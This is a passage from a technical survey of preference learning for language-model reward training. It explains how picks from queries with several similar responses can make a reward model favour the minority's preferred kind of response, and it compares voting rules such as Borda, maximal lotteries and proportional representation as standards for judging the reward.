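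The kind of response that most people prefer can get the lower reward only if the policy also writes it more often than the share of people who prefer it. This is because F(z) is always smaller than z when z is above one half, so a reversal requires z to be greater than p. If 60% of people want detailed answers, a model that writes them half the time, or even 60% of the time, will not cause a reversal, but a model that writes them 80% of the time may, depending on the size of the query.

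In the next table, the policy is still at z = 0.8 and the population is still split 60% and 40%. The table lists the offered share, the score gap that minimises the loss, and the resulting share of kind 1 in the trained policy's output. The last three columns come from solving the formulas above numerically.

| Responses per query | Offered share of kind 1 | Score gap, kind 1 minus kind 2 | Kind 1 in the output, β = 1 | Kind 1 in the output, β = 0.1 |
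|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | +0.41 | 86% | 99.6% |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 4 | 0.663 | −0.30 | 75% | 17% |
| 5 | 0.703 | −0.50 | 71% | 3% |
| 10 | 0.776 | −0.91 | 62% | less than 0.1% |

Going from two responses to four turns near-certain success into failure when β is 0.1. Using more responses increases the error, and collecting more annotations of the same kind makes the wrong answer more precise without correcting it.

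These figures are for a contested question. If 95% of annotators prefer a correct answer to a wrong one, the wrong answer would get the higher reward only if there were more than 20 responses per query, nearly all of them correct. The risk is greatest where people are fairly evenly divided, as they may be over length, tone or political slant.

### The simulation

Xu and colleagues checked the result by simulating the population in the table. They set β to 1 and used a starting policy in which 80% of responses are of kind 1. They ran the simulation 100 times, both for reward learning followed by policy optimisation and for DPO. Both methods worked with queries of two responses and failed with larger ones.

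Three responses would be unsuitable for such a test because the offered share is then exactly 0.6, as the table shows. The expected gap is therefore zero, and which kind comes out ahead in any one run depends on sampling noise. A reliable reversal requires at least four responses in this set-up.

With β at 1, the damage is also fairly mild. After training on queries of ten responses, the policy still writes kind 1 in 62% of cases, and this share approaches 60% as the number of responses per query grows. This is a failure because training on the choices of a population that mostly wants kind 1 has made kind 1 less common. With the smaller values of β that developers often use, the same fitted rewards would produce a policy that mostly writes kind 2.

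The simulated annotators follow the dichotomy model exactly, so the simulation confirms that the algorithms behave as the propositions predict, but it doesn't test whether real annotators choose that way. A separate experiment, which uses a real reward model and choices simulated by GPT-4, is a little closer to practice.

### Why the incentive is perverse

Two hypothetical developers both want to serve the same 60–40 population. Each collects picks from queries of four responses and trains with β at 0.1. The first starts with a model that writes each kind half the time, so the offered share is 0.5, kind 1 gets the higher reward, and the trained policy writes kind 1 about 99% of the time. The second starts with a model that writes kind 1 in 80% of its responses, and the trained policy writes it only 17% of the time.

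The second developer's model started closer to what most people want but finished much further away. The starting model writes the popular kind of response so often that the queries contain many near-duplicates of it, which split the majority's picks. The rarer kind usually appears alone and gets all the picks of the people who want it. A response therefore earns a higher reward partly because it is unusual among the model's own outputs.

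This situation can arise in ordinary practice. Fine-tuning before RLHF raises z if most people like the example answers, and further training on comparisons between two responses would raise it again. If the developer then switches to larger queries to save annotators' time, the reward may start to work against what the earlier training achieved.

A very high z also makes the problem harder to detect. If 95% of the model's responses are of kind 1, fewer than one in five queries of four responses contain both kinds, so most of the data looks uninformative. Which kind gets the higher reward depends on the remaining queries, nearly all of which have three responses of kind 1 and one of kind 2.

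Developers could run a simple check on their own data by comparing each kind of response's share of the responses offered with its share of the responses chosen, if they can sort responses into kinds. Sorting is fairly easy for length or format but harder for qualities such as tone, where a developer might not know in advance which kinds matter to people.

### Repeated training

Propositions 4 and 5 concern queries from one fixed policy. Many developers keep collecting choices as the policy changes, so the offered share changes too. The calculation below extends Xu and colleagues' result to this case and is not part of their paper.

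Suppose that at each step the developer draws fresh queries from the current policy, collects enough picks to fit the reward accurately, and discards the old data. The developer then moves the policy slightly towards the kind with the higher reward, without a KL penalty. If F(z) is less than p, kind 1 has the higher reward and z goes up. If F(z) is greater than p, z goes down. Because F(z) increases with z, both movements lead towards the point where

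F(z) = p.

There the offered and chosen shares are equal, the reward gap is zero, and the policy stops changing.

With three responses the equation is (1 + z)/3 = p, so z = 3p − 1. When 60% of people want kind 1, the policy settles at producing it 80% of the time, from any starting mix that includes both kinds. If two thirds or more want kind 1, the equation has no solution strictly between 0 and 1, and the policy ends up producing only kind 1. If one third or less want it, the policy ends up producing only kind 2.

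For p = 0.6, larger queries move the resting point as follows:

| Responses per query | Kind 1 in the output once the policy settles |
|---|---|
| 2 | 100% |
| 3 | 80% |
| 4 | 68% |
| 5 | 64% |
| 10 | 60% |

As n grows, F(z) approaches z, so with very many responses the policy writes each kind about as often as people want it. Repeated training in small steps is thus much less damaging than a single round with a low β. The popular kind still gets the lower reward whenever it becomes too common, but it gets the higher reward again once it becomes scarcer. The policy never ends up writing mostly kind 2. Whether a mix of 60% and 40% would be a bad outcome depends on the developer's goal.

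A KL penalty moves the policy's final share of kind 1 towards the starting model's share. For example, if the starting model's share is 50% and each query has three responses, the final share is between 50% and 80%.

The calculation also depends on the steps being small. Suppose instead that the developer trains in full rounds, each time fitting a new reward model to queries of four responses from the latest policy, then optimising from the original model with β at 0.1. The first round cuts kind 1 from 80% to 17%. Kind 2 now makes up most of the responses in the queries, so its supporters are the ones who split their picks. The next reward model therefore gives kind 1 a reward about 1.23 higher, three times the gap that comparing two responses would give. After the second round, the policy writes kind 1 almost every time.

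After that, almost no query contains both kinds, so the developer would need an enormous number of queries to learn anything about the difference. The developer would conclude that people want kind 2 if they stopped after the first round, but that nearly everyone wants kind 1 if they stopped after the second. Keeping the old data would make these swings smaller, because the offered share would be an average over all the policies that had generated the queries, but the reward would also take longer to adjust when the policy moved too far.

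## Experiments with queries of more than two responses

The formula and the simulation assume the dichotomy model. Xu and colleagues also ran an experiment with real text and a trained reward model, but they used GPT-4 in place of human annotators.

### The Oppenheimer experiment

Every query used the same prompt, "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" The responses came from GPT-3.5, which tended to reply in one short sentence, and GPT-4, which tended to add a few facts about Oppenheimer. The researchers sampled 200 responses from each model and set half aside for testing. From the other half they built two training sets of 800 queries. Each query in the first set had one response from each model, and each query in the second had one from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4.

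GPT-4 then picked its favourite response from each query, following the 70–30 mix of informative and concise instructions described earlier. When told to look for a concise answer, it usually picked the response from GPT-3.5. It picked GPT-4's responses about 70% of the time in both training sets.

The reward model was a very small version of Google's PaLM 2 with an extra layer that outputs a score. The researchers trained it with the usual cross-entropy loss for 150 steps of 16 queries, or three passes through the data. They then tested it on 1,000 new pairs, each with one response from each model, and counted how often it gave the higher score to the response the simulated annotator picked. They averaged the results over three training runs.

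The reward model was right about 70% of the time after training on pairs, but after training on queries of four responses it was right less than half the time, which is worse than guessing.

The best possible accuracy is about 70%. The reward model's input doesn't include the instruction the annotator received, so the model will be right 70% of the time if it always scores GPT-4's response higher, and 30% of the time if it always scores GPT-3.5's higher. An accuracy below 50% therefore means that GPT-3.5's response got the higher score in most of the test pairs. The scores confirm that the reward model almost always scored GPT-4's response higher after training on pairs, but tended to score GPT-3.5's higher after training on queries of four.

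### Comparing the result with the formula

Every query in a training set had the same composition, so the offered share of GPT-4 is 1/2 or 3/4, and the function F isn't needed. When 70% of picks go to GPT-4, the formula for the score gap gives the following predictions. Only the first and third rows correspond to training sets in the experiment.

| GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 responses per query | Offered share of GPT-4 | Score gap, GPT-4 minus GPT-3.5 | Predicted picks for GPT-4 in a pair |
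|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 50% | +0.85 | 70% |
| 2 and 1 | 67% | +0.15 | 54% |
| 3 and 1 | 75% | −0.25 | 44% |
| 4 and 1 | 80% | −0.54 | 37% |

The formula predicts the reversal in the experiment, since GPT-4's share of the chosen responses (70%) was below its share of the responses offered (75%). The 5-point gap is small but unlikely to be due to chance alone, because the standard error of a 70% share from 800 queries is about 1.6 percentage points.

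Xu and colleagues write that the reversal happens even if a large majority of annotators prefer GPT-4's responses. With three GPT-4 responses against one other, it happens only if that majority is below 75%. If 80% of the picks had gone to GPT-4, its responses would still have scored higher by ln(4/3), or about 0.29. Removing one GPT-4 response from each query would also have prevented the reversal.

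### An error in the explanation

The example that Xu and colleagues use to explain the result contains a mistake. An annotator sees one concise and one informative response and picks the concise one with probability 2/5. Under IIA, adding two more informative responses would reduce this probability to 2/11, or about 18%, not increase it to 2/3 as the paper claims. IIA keeps the odds of choosing the concise response over each informative one at 2 to 3, so the odds against three of them are 2 to 9. If the annotator were indifferent among the informative responses, the probability of choosing the concise one would stay at 2/5.

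The figure of 2/3 is correct for the opposite step, from four responses to two. Suppose annotators pick the concise response 2/5 of the time when the query also has three informative ones. Each informative response then gets 1/5 of the picks, and under IIA annotators should prefer the concise response to any one of them 2/3 of the time. The experiment uses this step, since the reward model is trained on queries of four responses and then has to predict choices between two. The mistake doesn't affect the experimental results.

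### Limits of the experiment

The experiment confirms that a neural network trained in the ordinary way makes the error the formula predicts. It is weaker evidence about how often developers would encounter the problem.

Xu and colleagues say that other prompts led to similar results, but they present only this one. It is a short factual question, and the researchers scripted the disagreement. They also used two models with different styles, which made the two kinds of response easy to tell apart.

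The fixed three-to-one mix of responses is also unusual. If one policy generated all four responses independently, it would have to produce the informative kind about 88% of the time before a 70% majority lost.

The researchers didn't train a policy on the faulty scores, but under the formula for the optimal policy with β = 0.1, a score gap of 0.25 would multiply the odds of a concise response by about 12.

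GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM 2 date from 2022 and 2023 and are now outdated. A more capable reward model wouldn't remove the problem, because the loss function causes it, and fitting the same choices more closely would produce the same wrong scores. The outcome could differ today if annotators and AI judges don't split their choices among similar responses as the simulated annotators did.

### Adding a similar response to a query

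Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested this with newer models. They had eight inexpensive models answer 200 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between anonymous responses from two models. Some of the eight were siblings, such as two versions of Mistral Small or two sizes of Llama 3.1. They then gave four AI judges (DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-4.1 nano, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) queries with three responses. One response came from a model with a sibling, one from an unrelated rival, and the third from either the sibling or another unrelated model of about the same strength.

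Under IIA, the odds of a judge picking the rival over the first model should not depend on the third response. If the sibling's responses were effectively duplicates of the first model's, the sibling would take half of the first model's picks and none of the rival's, and the log odds would rise by ln 2, or 0.69. They rose by 0.10 on average, about a seventh of that, and the average was positive for all four judges. The sibling therefore took a larger share of the first model's picks than of the rival's.

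That figure combines choices across prompts, which can create a shift even if the judges satisfy IIA on every prompt. Siblings tend to do well on the same prompts, so a strong sibling tends to appear in the queries where the first model is also strong. Within the same prompt, the average shift was 0.03, too small to distinguish from zero, though it was still 0.12 for both GPT-4.1 nano and DeepSeek V3.2.

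The comparison within prompts is more relevant to a reward model, which scores each response given its prompt. But it may understate the effect with human annotators. Each judge received the same instructions every time, so the set-up doesn't represent different types of annotators. If a judge's repeated choices on one prompt differ only through independent errors, even perfect near-duplicates may not violate IIA. Xu and colleagues got a much stronger effect by instructing GPT-4 to use different preferences on different occasions.

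Bakshi and colleagues took their human evidence from PRISM, a dataset in which 1,396 people rated two to four responses to their own prompts on a scale from 1 to 100. The responses came from 21 models from late 2023, and the researchers treated the top-rated response as the person's choice. After they adjusted for each model's average, ratings of two versions of the same model had a correlation of 0.50, compared with 0.14 for unrelated models. People who liked one version's response more than usual thus tended to like the other's too, and IIA should fail when preferences are correlated in this way. The choices were less conclusive, because adding the other version clearly shifted them only for Claude 2.0 and Claude 2.1, and adding a different size of the same model produced no clear shift.

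In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) ran a cleaner test, using short labels instead of full responses. They studied Jev, a commercial model that reads a text and gives a probability to each label on a list. They started with the correct label and the strongest wrong one, then added a paraphrase of the wrong one. Across 547 uncertain cases, the average probability of the correct label fell only from 0.656 to 0.640, whereas the logit model predicts a fall to about 0.49. The wrong label and its paraphrase split the remaining probability roughly two to one.

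Kev-4B, another model given the same test, scores each label separately, as a reward model scores responses. Its probability for the correct label fell nearly as far as the logit model predicts. Judges that see all the options together can thus keep an option's share steady when a paraphrase of a rival is added, while a model that scores options one at a time does not.

The last column uses each shift to calculate how large a majority a near-copy could overturn. Suppose a response would beat its rival in a pair with probability p. Adding a near-copy of the response lowers its fitted score relative to the rival's by the size of the shift, so the response falls behind if the shift is larger than ln(p/(1 − p)).

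| Who chose | Added option | Shift in log-odds towards the rival (95% interval) | Majorities at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dichotomy model | perfect near-duplicate | 0.69 | below 67% |
| People in PRISM | Claude 2.1 beside 2.0, or the reverse | 0.40 (0.08 to 0.69) | below 60% |
| Jev | paraphrased label | 0.37 (0.34 to 0.40) | below 59% |
| People in PRISM | another version, both version pairs together | 0.17 (−0.06 to 0.39) | below 54% |
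| Four AI judges, prompts combined | response from a sibling model | 0.10 (0.05 to 0.16) | below 52% |
| Four AI judges, within prompts | response from a sibling model | 0.03 (−0.03 to 0.09) | below 51% |

On these figures, one extra near-copy would overturn only fairly narrow majorities. The effect would be larger if a query contained several near-copies, or if the copies were more alike than the responses of two sibling models. The theory's basic pattern has some support, but the 60–40 reversal in the standard example requires closer substitutes than most of these responses.

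### IIA in other choice data

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues cite statistical tests from *On the Relevance of Irrelevant Alternatives* (Benson, Kumar and Tomkins, 2016) as evidence that many datasets violate IIA. But a real violation can make little difference to predictions. When Cherapanamjeri and colleagues fitted a model with correlated tastes to people's rankings of sushi, it correctly predicted 68% of held-out preferences between two items, compared with 66% for the logit model. On ratings of jokes and films, the two models did about equally well. Those datasets contain few items as similar as two wordings of one answer, so we can't tell from them how large the error would be for near-duplicate text.

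Votes between pairs of chatbots also depart from the logit model. If each chatbot has one score, two chatbots' results against others determine how often one should beat the other. In the Arena data that Bakshi and colleagues analysed, Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of the votes that weren't ties, while their results against the same other chatbots implied 60.3%. Across 1.8 million votes, the log-odds between two versions of the same chatbot were 1.37 times as large as their scores predicted. Correlated tastes could explain this, because whatever a voter likes or dislikes about both responses cancels out when the two are compared, so the few remaining differences decide more of the votes.

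In the same votes, people declared a tie 44% of the time between two versions of the same model, compared with 35% between unrelated models. They still picked a winner in more than half of the votes between versions, so people may not be indifferent between similar responses, and their picks may not split evenly. An uneven split can keep the better of two similar responses ahead of a dissimilar rival.

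AI models' own choices between pairs can also be hard to reconcile with a single score. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, a single-score model implies that A beats C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested whether departures from this rule could be sampling noise and found that they were too large and frequent for that in every combination of model and dataset it covered.

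### Decoys and the order of responses

Under the decoy effect, adding a response would draw people towards the one it resembles, which is the opposite of what near-duplicates do. Rajput and colleagues looked for this effect in Jev, but a label similar to the strongest wrong answer took probability from that answer, and a label similar to the correct answer had no clear effect. Some of Jev's violations had little to do with similarity. Adding a news topic to a list of banking requests typically moved the log-odds between the two leading labels by about 0.2, even though the topic received at most 0.1% of the probability. Repeating an identical query produced variation of about 0.16.

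In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between investments. Adding a third investment that was plainly worse than the other two could change how strongly a model preferred one of those two, though its ranking of them stayed relatively stable. Moving an investment within the list could also change how much a model valued it.

AI judges of text have similar problems, including known biases towards certain positions and longer responses (*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, 2026). Position also influences people. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, describes an experiment in which people choosing among four identical pairs of stockings favoured the rightmost over the leftmost by almost four to one.

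If developers shuffle the responses, a position bias can't cause the reversal by itself. Suppose a judge ignores the content in a fraction e of queries and picks whatever is in the first position. Shuffling makes those picks random, so the chosen share of a kind becomes

(1 − e) × its true support + e × its offered share.

This moves the chosen share towards the offered share but never past it. In the Oppenheimer experiment, a judge that did this in a fifth of queries would have raised GPT-4's chosen share from 70% to 71%, still below the 75% it needed. A preference for length, by contrast, depends on the response's content, not its position, so it would add to the support for longer responses even with shuffling.

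Wu also tested how firmly people hold their choices. Fifty participants compared pairs of AI responses, and in some trials the next page showed them the response they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They missed 91% of these swaps. Some of the disagreement among annotators may therefore reflect weak or momentary preferences instead of lasting differences in taste. Near-duplicates do less harm if that variation affects each response separately, but the experiment used only pairs, so it didn't test this.

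### How similar are the responses in a query?

The size of the problem also depends on how often a query contains near-duplicates. Bakshi and colleagues measured the overlap in wording between pairs of responses to the same prompt. Responses from two versions of one model were 2.4 to 3.0 standard deviations more alike than those from the average pair of models, and responses from two sizes of one model were 1.5 to 1.7 standard deviations more alike. In PRISM, Claude 2.0 and Claude 2.1 gave identical responses in 25 queries.

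These figures come from comparing different models. Developers often sample all the responses to a query from one policy, which probably makes the responses even more alike, but overlap in wording doesn't measure how often annotators would be indifferent between them.

Bakshi and colleagues examined human choices between summaries sampled from the same policy, using data from 2020. The log-odds between two such summaries were 1.17 times as large as the scores implied, which would fit with correlated tastes. But the figure was only 1.02 in the training part of the data, and they judged the result inconclusive. MultiPref, another dataset they used, could allow a more direct test. It includes pairs of responses from the same model, each rated by two crowdworkers and two experts, so researchers could count how often all four saw no difference.

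## What it means to reward the wrong response

In the standard example, the reward model scores y3 highest, although 60% of people want the other kind of response. Whether that is an error depends on what the developer wants the reward to measure.

### Four standards

If the best response is the one that people pick most often from the query, y3 wins with 40% against 30% each for y1 and y2, and the reward model has ranked the responses correctly. This standard, called plurality in elections, makes sense when the product shows users the whole query. A customer-service tool that shows an agent all three messages and highlights one should highlight y3, because the agent is most likely to send it. Plurality makes less sense for a chatbot that gives each user a single answer. Having y2 in the query doesn't make y1 any worse for a user who wants kind 1, yet under plurality any kind of response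 would lose if the query contained enough rewordings of it.

By pairwise majority, kind 1 wins, since 60% of people prefer either y1 or y2 to y3.

If we judge by average benefit, the better kind of response depends on how much each group gains from the kind it wants. If everyone gains 1 from the kind they want and nothing from the other, kind 1 provides an average of 0.6 and kind 2 an average of 0.4. But the 40% who want kind 2 might gain twice as much from it, perhaps because they find long answers hard to read while the others only mildly prefer detail. Kind 2 would then provide an average of 0.8, compared with 0.6 for kind 1. Kind 2 is better whenever the 40% gain more than 1.5 times as much as the 60%.

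Proportional representation applies to the policy's output as a whole. Since 60% of people want kind 1 and 40% want kind 2, the policy should write the two kinds in those proportions.

| Standard | Comparison in the standard example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent single pick | 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 | y3 |
| Pairwise majority | 60% to 40% | kind 1 |
| Average benefit, everyone gains equally | 0.6 to 0.4 | kind 1 |
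| Average benefit, the 40% gain twice as much | 0.6 to 0.8 | kind 2 |
| Proportional representation | shares of the population | a 60–40 mix |

Xu and colleagues assume that everyone gains equally when they call the incentive perverse, so pairwise majority and average benefit both support their judgment. The annotators' choices alone can't confirm that the gains are equal, because the 40% would choose y3 whether they gained 1 from it or 2.

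None of the four standards favours a response if every annotator prefers the same alternative to it. Standard reward learning can favour such a response, for reasons unrelated to near-duplicates. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof of this for reward models that score text by a weighted sum of fixed features. Such a model fits all the comparisons with one set of weights, and the other comparisons can shift those weights enough that the response everyone prefers gets the lower score.

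### The average win rate

When developers train on pairs, they get a ranking by yet another standard, the average win rate. Procaccia and colleagues define it as the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers a response to another one, averaged over all m responses in the set:

average win rate of x = (1/m) Σ P(x preferred to y),

where the comparison of x with itself counts as one half. In the standard example y1 scores (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.6)/3, or about 53%. So does y2, while y3 scores (0.4 + 0.4 + 0.5)/3, or about 43%.

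The Borda count, the voting rule from the earlier colour example, gives the same ranking. A candidate's Borda score is the number of rivals each voter ranks below it, summed over all voters. Dividing this score by the number of voters gives the sum of the candidate's win rates against its rivals.

To see why Bradley–Terry training ranks responses this way, suppose that the data cover every pair equally often and that each response can have any score. The slope of the loss with respect to r(x) is then proportional to the average win rate that the model predicts for x minus the one in the data. At the minimum the two must be equal, so

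average win rate of x = (1/m) Σ 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x) − r(y)))).

The right-hand side rises with r(x), and every response is compared with the same scores r(y). A response with a higher average win rate must therefore have a higher score. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo. Procaccia and colleagues show that the ranking stays the same when developers add the usual small penalty on large scores.

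With only two kinds of response, the kind that wins a majority also has the higher average win rate. With three or more, a different kind can have the highest average win rate, as when red overtook blue in the voting example.

The case for the average win rate is that it rewards broad acceptability. A response does well if most people prefer it to most of the others, even if few would rank it first. This tends to favour compromises over responses that divide people, which is also why critics of the Borda count object that it favours bland options.

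Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, illustrate that objection with summaries of different lengths and three equally common types of user:

| Summary | Type A | Type B | Type C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

If each type chooses by the logit model, the medium summary beats each of the others in about 50.3% of comparisons, so it wins by both average win rate and pairwise majority. But it has the lowest average reward, because type A would gain far more from a long summary, and type B from a short one, than anyone would gain from the medium one.

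The average win rate also depends on which responses the developer compares. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that Bradley–Terry training finds the scores whose predictions are closest to people's pairwise preferences, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. If no set of scores can match every pair, changing those weights can change the ranking. In one of Shirali and colleagues' examples, y1 and y2 are equally common in the data and a third response is rare. Raising the third response's share from 2% to 4% puts y1 ahead of y2, and collecting more comparisons in the same proportions would not undo the change.

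Shirali and colleagues found similar effects in a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people in the United States how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. The four possible answers ranged from "very likely" to "not at all likely". The researchers estimated rewards for Republicans, Democrats and everyone else from the answers each group gave. The third answer had the highest average win rate, although it was only the second or third choice of each group, while "not at all likely" had the highest average reward. Moderately changing how often each answer appeared in the comparisons changed which one had the highest average win rate. Because the rewards came from an assumed choice model, the example is better evidence that the two rankings can differ on realistic opinions than of how often they do.

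### Maximal lotteries

A response that beats every other response by majority is a Condorcet winner, and a developer who believes in majority rule will want the policy to write it. But there may be no such response, even if each person has a consistent ranking. Suppose Ana ranks three colours red, blue, green, Bob ranks them green, red, blue, and Carla ranks them blue, green, red. Two of the three prefer red to blue, two prefer blue to green, and two prefer green to red.

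Maximal lotteries extend majority rule to such cases by choosing a probability distribution over responses instead of a single response. Define the margin M(x, y) as the share of people who prefer x to y minus the share who prefer y to x. A distribution p is a maximal lottery if, for every other distribution q,

Σ p(x) · M(x, y) · q(y) ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over all pairs of responses. In other words, if we draw one response from p and another from q, people on average prefer the first at least as often as the second. At least one such distribution always exists. In the example with Ana, Bob and Carla, it gives each colour a probability of one third. When there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery always chooses it.

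In the standard example, y1 and y2 tie, and each beats y3 by a margin of 0.2. Any mix of y1 and y2 is a maximal lottery, but a mix that includes y3 is not, because it would lose to y1. Kind 1, which includes both y1 and y2, therefore gets all the probability, as it would if y2 were not in the query.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues ran the colour simulation described earlier on Gemma 2, an open model with two billion parameters. They generated 2,048 comparisons for each population and trained the RLHF and lottery policies without a KL penalty. When the preferences formed a cycle, the lottery policy gave each colour about a third of the time, while the RLHF policy settled on one colour. In the five-person example, adding green switched the RLHF policy from blue to red but left the lottery policy on blue.

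The lottery method, self-play preference optimization, samples several answers from the current policy and rewards each by how often people would prefer it to the others in the sample. At first the policy writes all three colours, and red does best because everyone prefers it to green. As green disappears from the output, more of red's comparisons are with blue, which people prefer to red by 60 to 40, so training then raises the probability of blue. The RLHF reward, by contrast, stays fixed during training, so red's score still includes its wins over green.

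This was a very simple test, with three one-word answers and win rates that the researchers counted directly from the data. For open-ended text, a developer would have to train a model to predict which of two responses people prefer. Methods in the *Nash learning from human feedback* family, which includes self-play preference optimization, do this and usually add a KL penalty.

#### The data a maximal lottery needs

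A maximal lottery requires only the majority margin for each pair of responses. Pairwise comparisons and full rankings both provide these margins, since a full ranking orders every pair in it. Single picks from larger queries generally don't. When an annotator picks y1 from three responses, we learn that they like it at least as much as the other two, but not which of those two they prefer.

In the standard example, anyone who picks y1 likes y2 equally well, so y1 beats y3 by 60 to 40. But the same picks could come from people with three distinct tastes. If everyone whose favourite was y1 or y2 ranked y3 second, y3 would beat both y1 and y2 by 70 to 30 and should win by majority rule. A developer who has only the picks from this one query can't tell which population produced them. Picks from many overlapping queries could help distinguish the two populations, but only with a choice model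 other than the logit.

#### Majorities and minorities

Exact copies of a response don't affect maximal lotteries, but Halpern and colleagues point out that adding an almost identical response can. If 50.1% of people prefer y2 to y1, adding y2 moves all of y1's probability to y2. This does little harm in the standard example, where y1 and y2 are of the same kind, but it means the probabilities of individual responses can be unstable.

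There may be no response that a majority prefers to every other possible response. Maura-Rivero and colleagues argue that there is still always a smallest group of responses that each beat everything outside it, and that a policy does well enough if it stays within this group. For a request to summarise the French Revolution, the group might contain many good summaries, with no majority agreement on which is best.

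A more serious objection is that when 51% of annotators favor one response, a maximal lottery gives the other 49% nothing, however much they care. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, where they prove that, without a KL penalty and with no ties, Nash learning produces a mix of responses exactly when there is no Condorcet winner. They also show that, for a fixed number of annotators whose rankings vary at random, the chance of a Condorcet winner approaches zero as the number of responses grows. With three annotators, this chance falls roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of responses.

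Their result offers less protection when the same majority always prefers one kind of response, as in the standard example. There, 60% of people always prefer kind 1, so adding responses does not create a cycle between the two kinds. Even when a lottery mixes responses, their probabilities depend on which responses a majority prefers to which others, so a minority's share of the output needn't match its share of the population.

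### Proportional representation

A policy could give each group its share by choosing a person at random for every answer and writing the response that person likes best. Social choice theorists call this rule a random dictatorship. Maura-Rivero and colleagues suggest that a language model that has only been pretrained resembles one, except that people who wrote more of the training text have a better chance of being chosen.

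Under proportional representation, the scores in the standard example can lead to exactly the right policy. If β is 1 and the starting model writes the three responses equally often, the trained policy writes each kind of response as often as annotators pick it, so 60% of its output is of kind 1. The fall to 62% in Xu and colleagues' simulation is a failure under majority rule, but it is also close to the share required under proportional representation.

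The agreement disappears when β is 0.1, because an output with only 10% of kind 1 matches neither the majority's preference nor the population's split. A developer who wants proportional output therefore can't judge the reward model without considering the starting model and the KL penalty.

The case for proportional representation is strongest for questions of taste or opinion, where always giving the majority's answer would make other views disappear. But fewer people get the answer they want. If the policy doesn't know who is asking, a 60–40 mix satisfies 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of users, compared with 60% if it always writes kind 1. On factual questions, proportional representation could require the policy to repeat a false belief as often as people hold it. Halpern and colleagues discuss alternatives that avoid some of these problems, such as training several policies and using the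 one that best fits a user's stated preference.

### Why pairwise choices don't reveal the average reward

Average benefit is the only one of the four standards that depends on how much people care. Shirali and colleagues argue for it on the grounds that a person's choices don't determine the absolute level of their rewards. Adding 10 to all of one person's rewards changes neither their choices nor which response has the highest average. But it can change who is worst off, and so which response a developer should choose to help the worst-off person. They prove that, under mild conditions, only averages and other weighted sums rank the responses the same way for every set of rewards that fits people's choices.

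But an average requires a common unit for different people's gains. In the logit model, that unit comes from how consistently people choose, so someone who chooses carelessly appears to care less. Averages also ignore how benefits are distributed. In an example from Halpern and colleagues, one response gives everybody a utility of 2, while another gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. Both average 2, but many people would consider the first fairer.

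Procaccia and colleagues prove that no algorithm can reliably recover the average reward of a mixed population from anonymous pairwise choices, even with unlimited data. Their proof needs only two responses, a and b, and two equally common types of annotator who each choose according to the logit model. The numbers below are one example of their construction.

| | Reward for b minus reward for a | How often they pick a |
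|---|---|---|
| Population 1, both types | 0.69 | 1/3 |
| Population 2, first type | 13.8 | almost never |
| Population 2, second type | −0.69 | 2/3 |

In each population, annotators choose response a one third of the time overall, so the data look the same. But the average reward for b exceeds that for a by 0.69 in the first population and by about 6.6 in the second. Annotators who already pick b almost every time can't pick it much more often, however much they value it. The reward these annotators assign to b could therefore double or triple with hardly any effect on the choices, and the error in the estimated average has no upper limit.

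An algorithm can do better with more information. Halpern and colleagues report that with one comparison from each annotator, it can't distinguish a population in which nobody cares from one that is evenly split between strong opposing views. Two comparisons each can be enough to identify the mix of annotator types, under certain assumptions about how rewards relate to the features of a response.

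A method that relies on anonymous comparisons can lose much of the achievable average reward. These results assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that annotators follow a Bradley–Terry model, in which a number η sets how sharply choices respond to rewards. When η is large, every method has a worst case in which the best achievable average reward is at least about η/2 times what the method obtains. Maximal lotteries do no worse than this limit, while the ratio for standard reward learning without a KL penalty can be about η or more. A developer who cares about average benefit but has only pairwise choices therefore has some reason to use a majority rule such as maximal lotteries.

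### The sign estimator

*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) avoids the impossibility result by adding the assumption that individual rewards are spread symmetrically around the average, so that for everyone who values a response more than average by some amount, someone else values it less by the same amount. Under this assumption, the response that most people prefer in a pair also has the higher average reward.

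Standard training doesn't make full use of this, because it gives less weight to people with strong preferences. Aouad and colleagues show that when features are normally distributed and rewards are linear in them, the estimate points in the direction of a weighted average of people's tastes. A person's weight depends on the average of P(1 − P) over pairs, where P is the probability that they pick the first response. P(1 − P) is 0.25 for someone undecided between two responses and about 0.01 for someone who picks one of them 99% of the time.

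The sign estimator replaces the cross-entropy loss with a count of the pairs in which the annotator did not pick the higher-scoring response. Every wrong prediction counts equally, however large the gap between the two scores, so the best scores are those that agree with the majority on as many comparisons as possible. This count is hard to minimise because it changes in jumps, so in practice the researchers use a smooth approximation. They prove that, for linear rewards, the error shrinks at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the sample size, up to logarithmic factors. At that rate, halving the error takes about eight times as much data.

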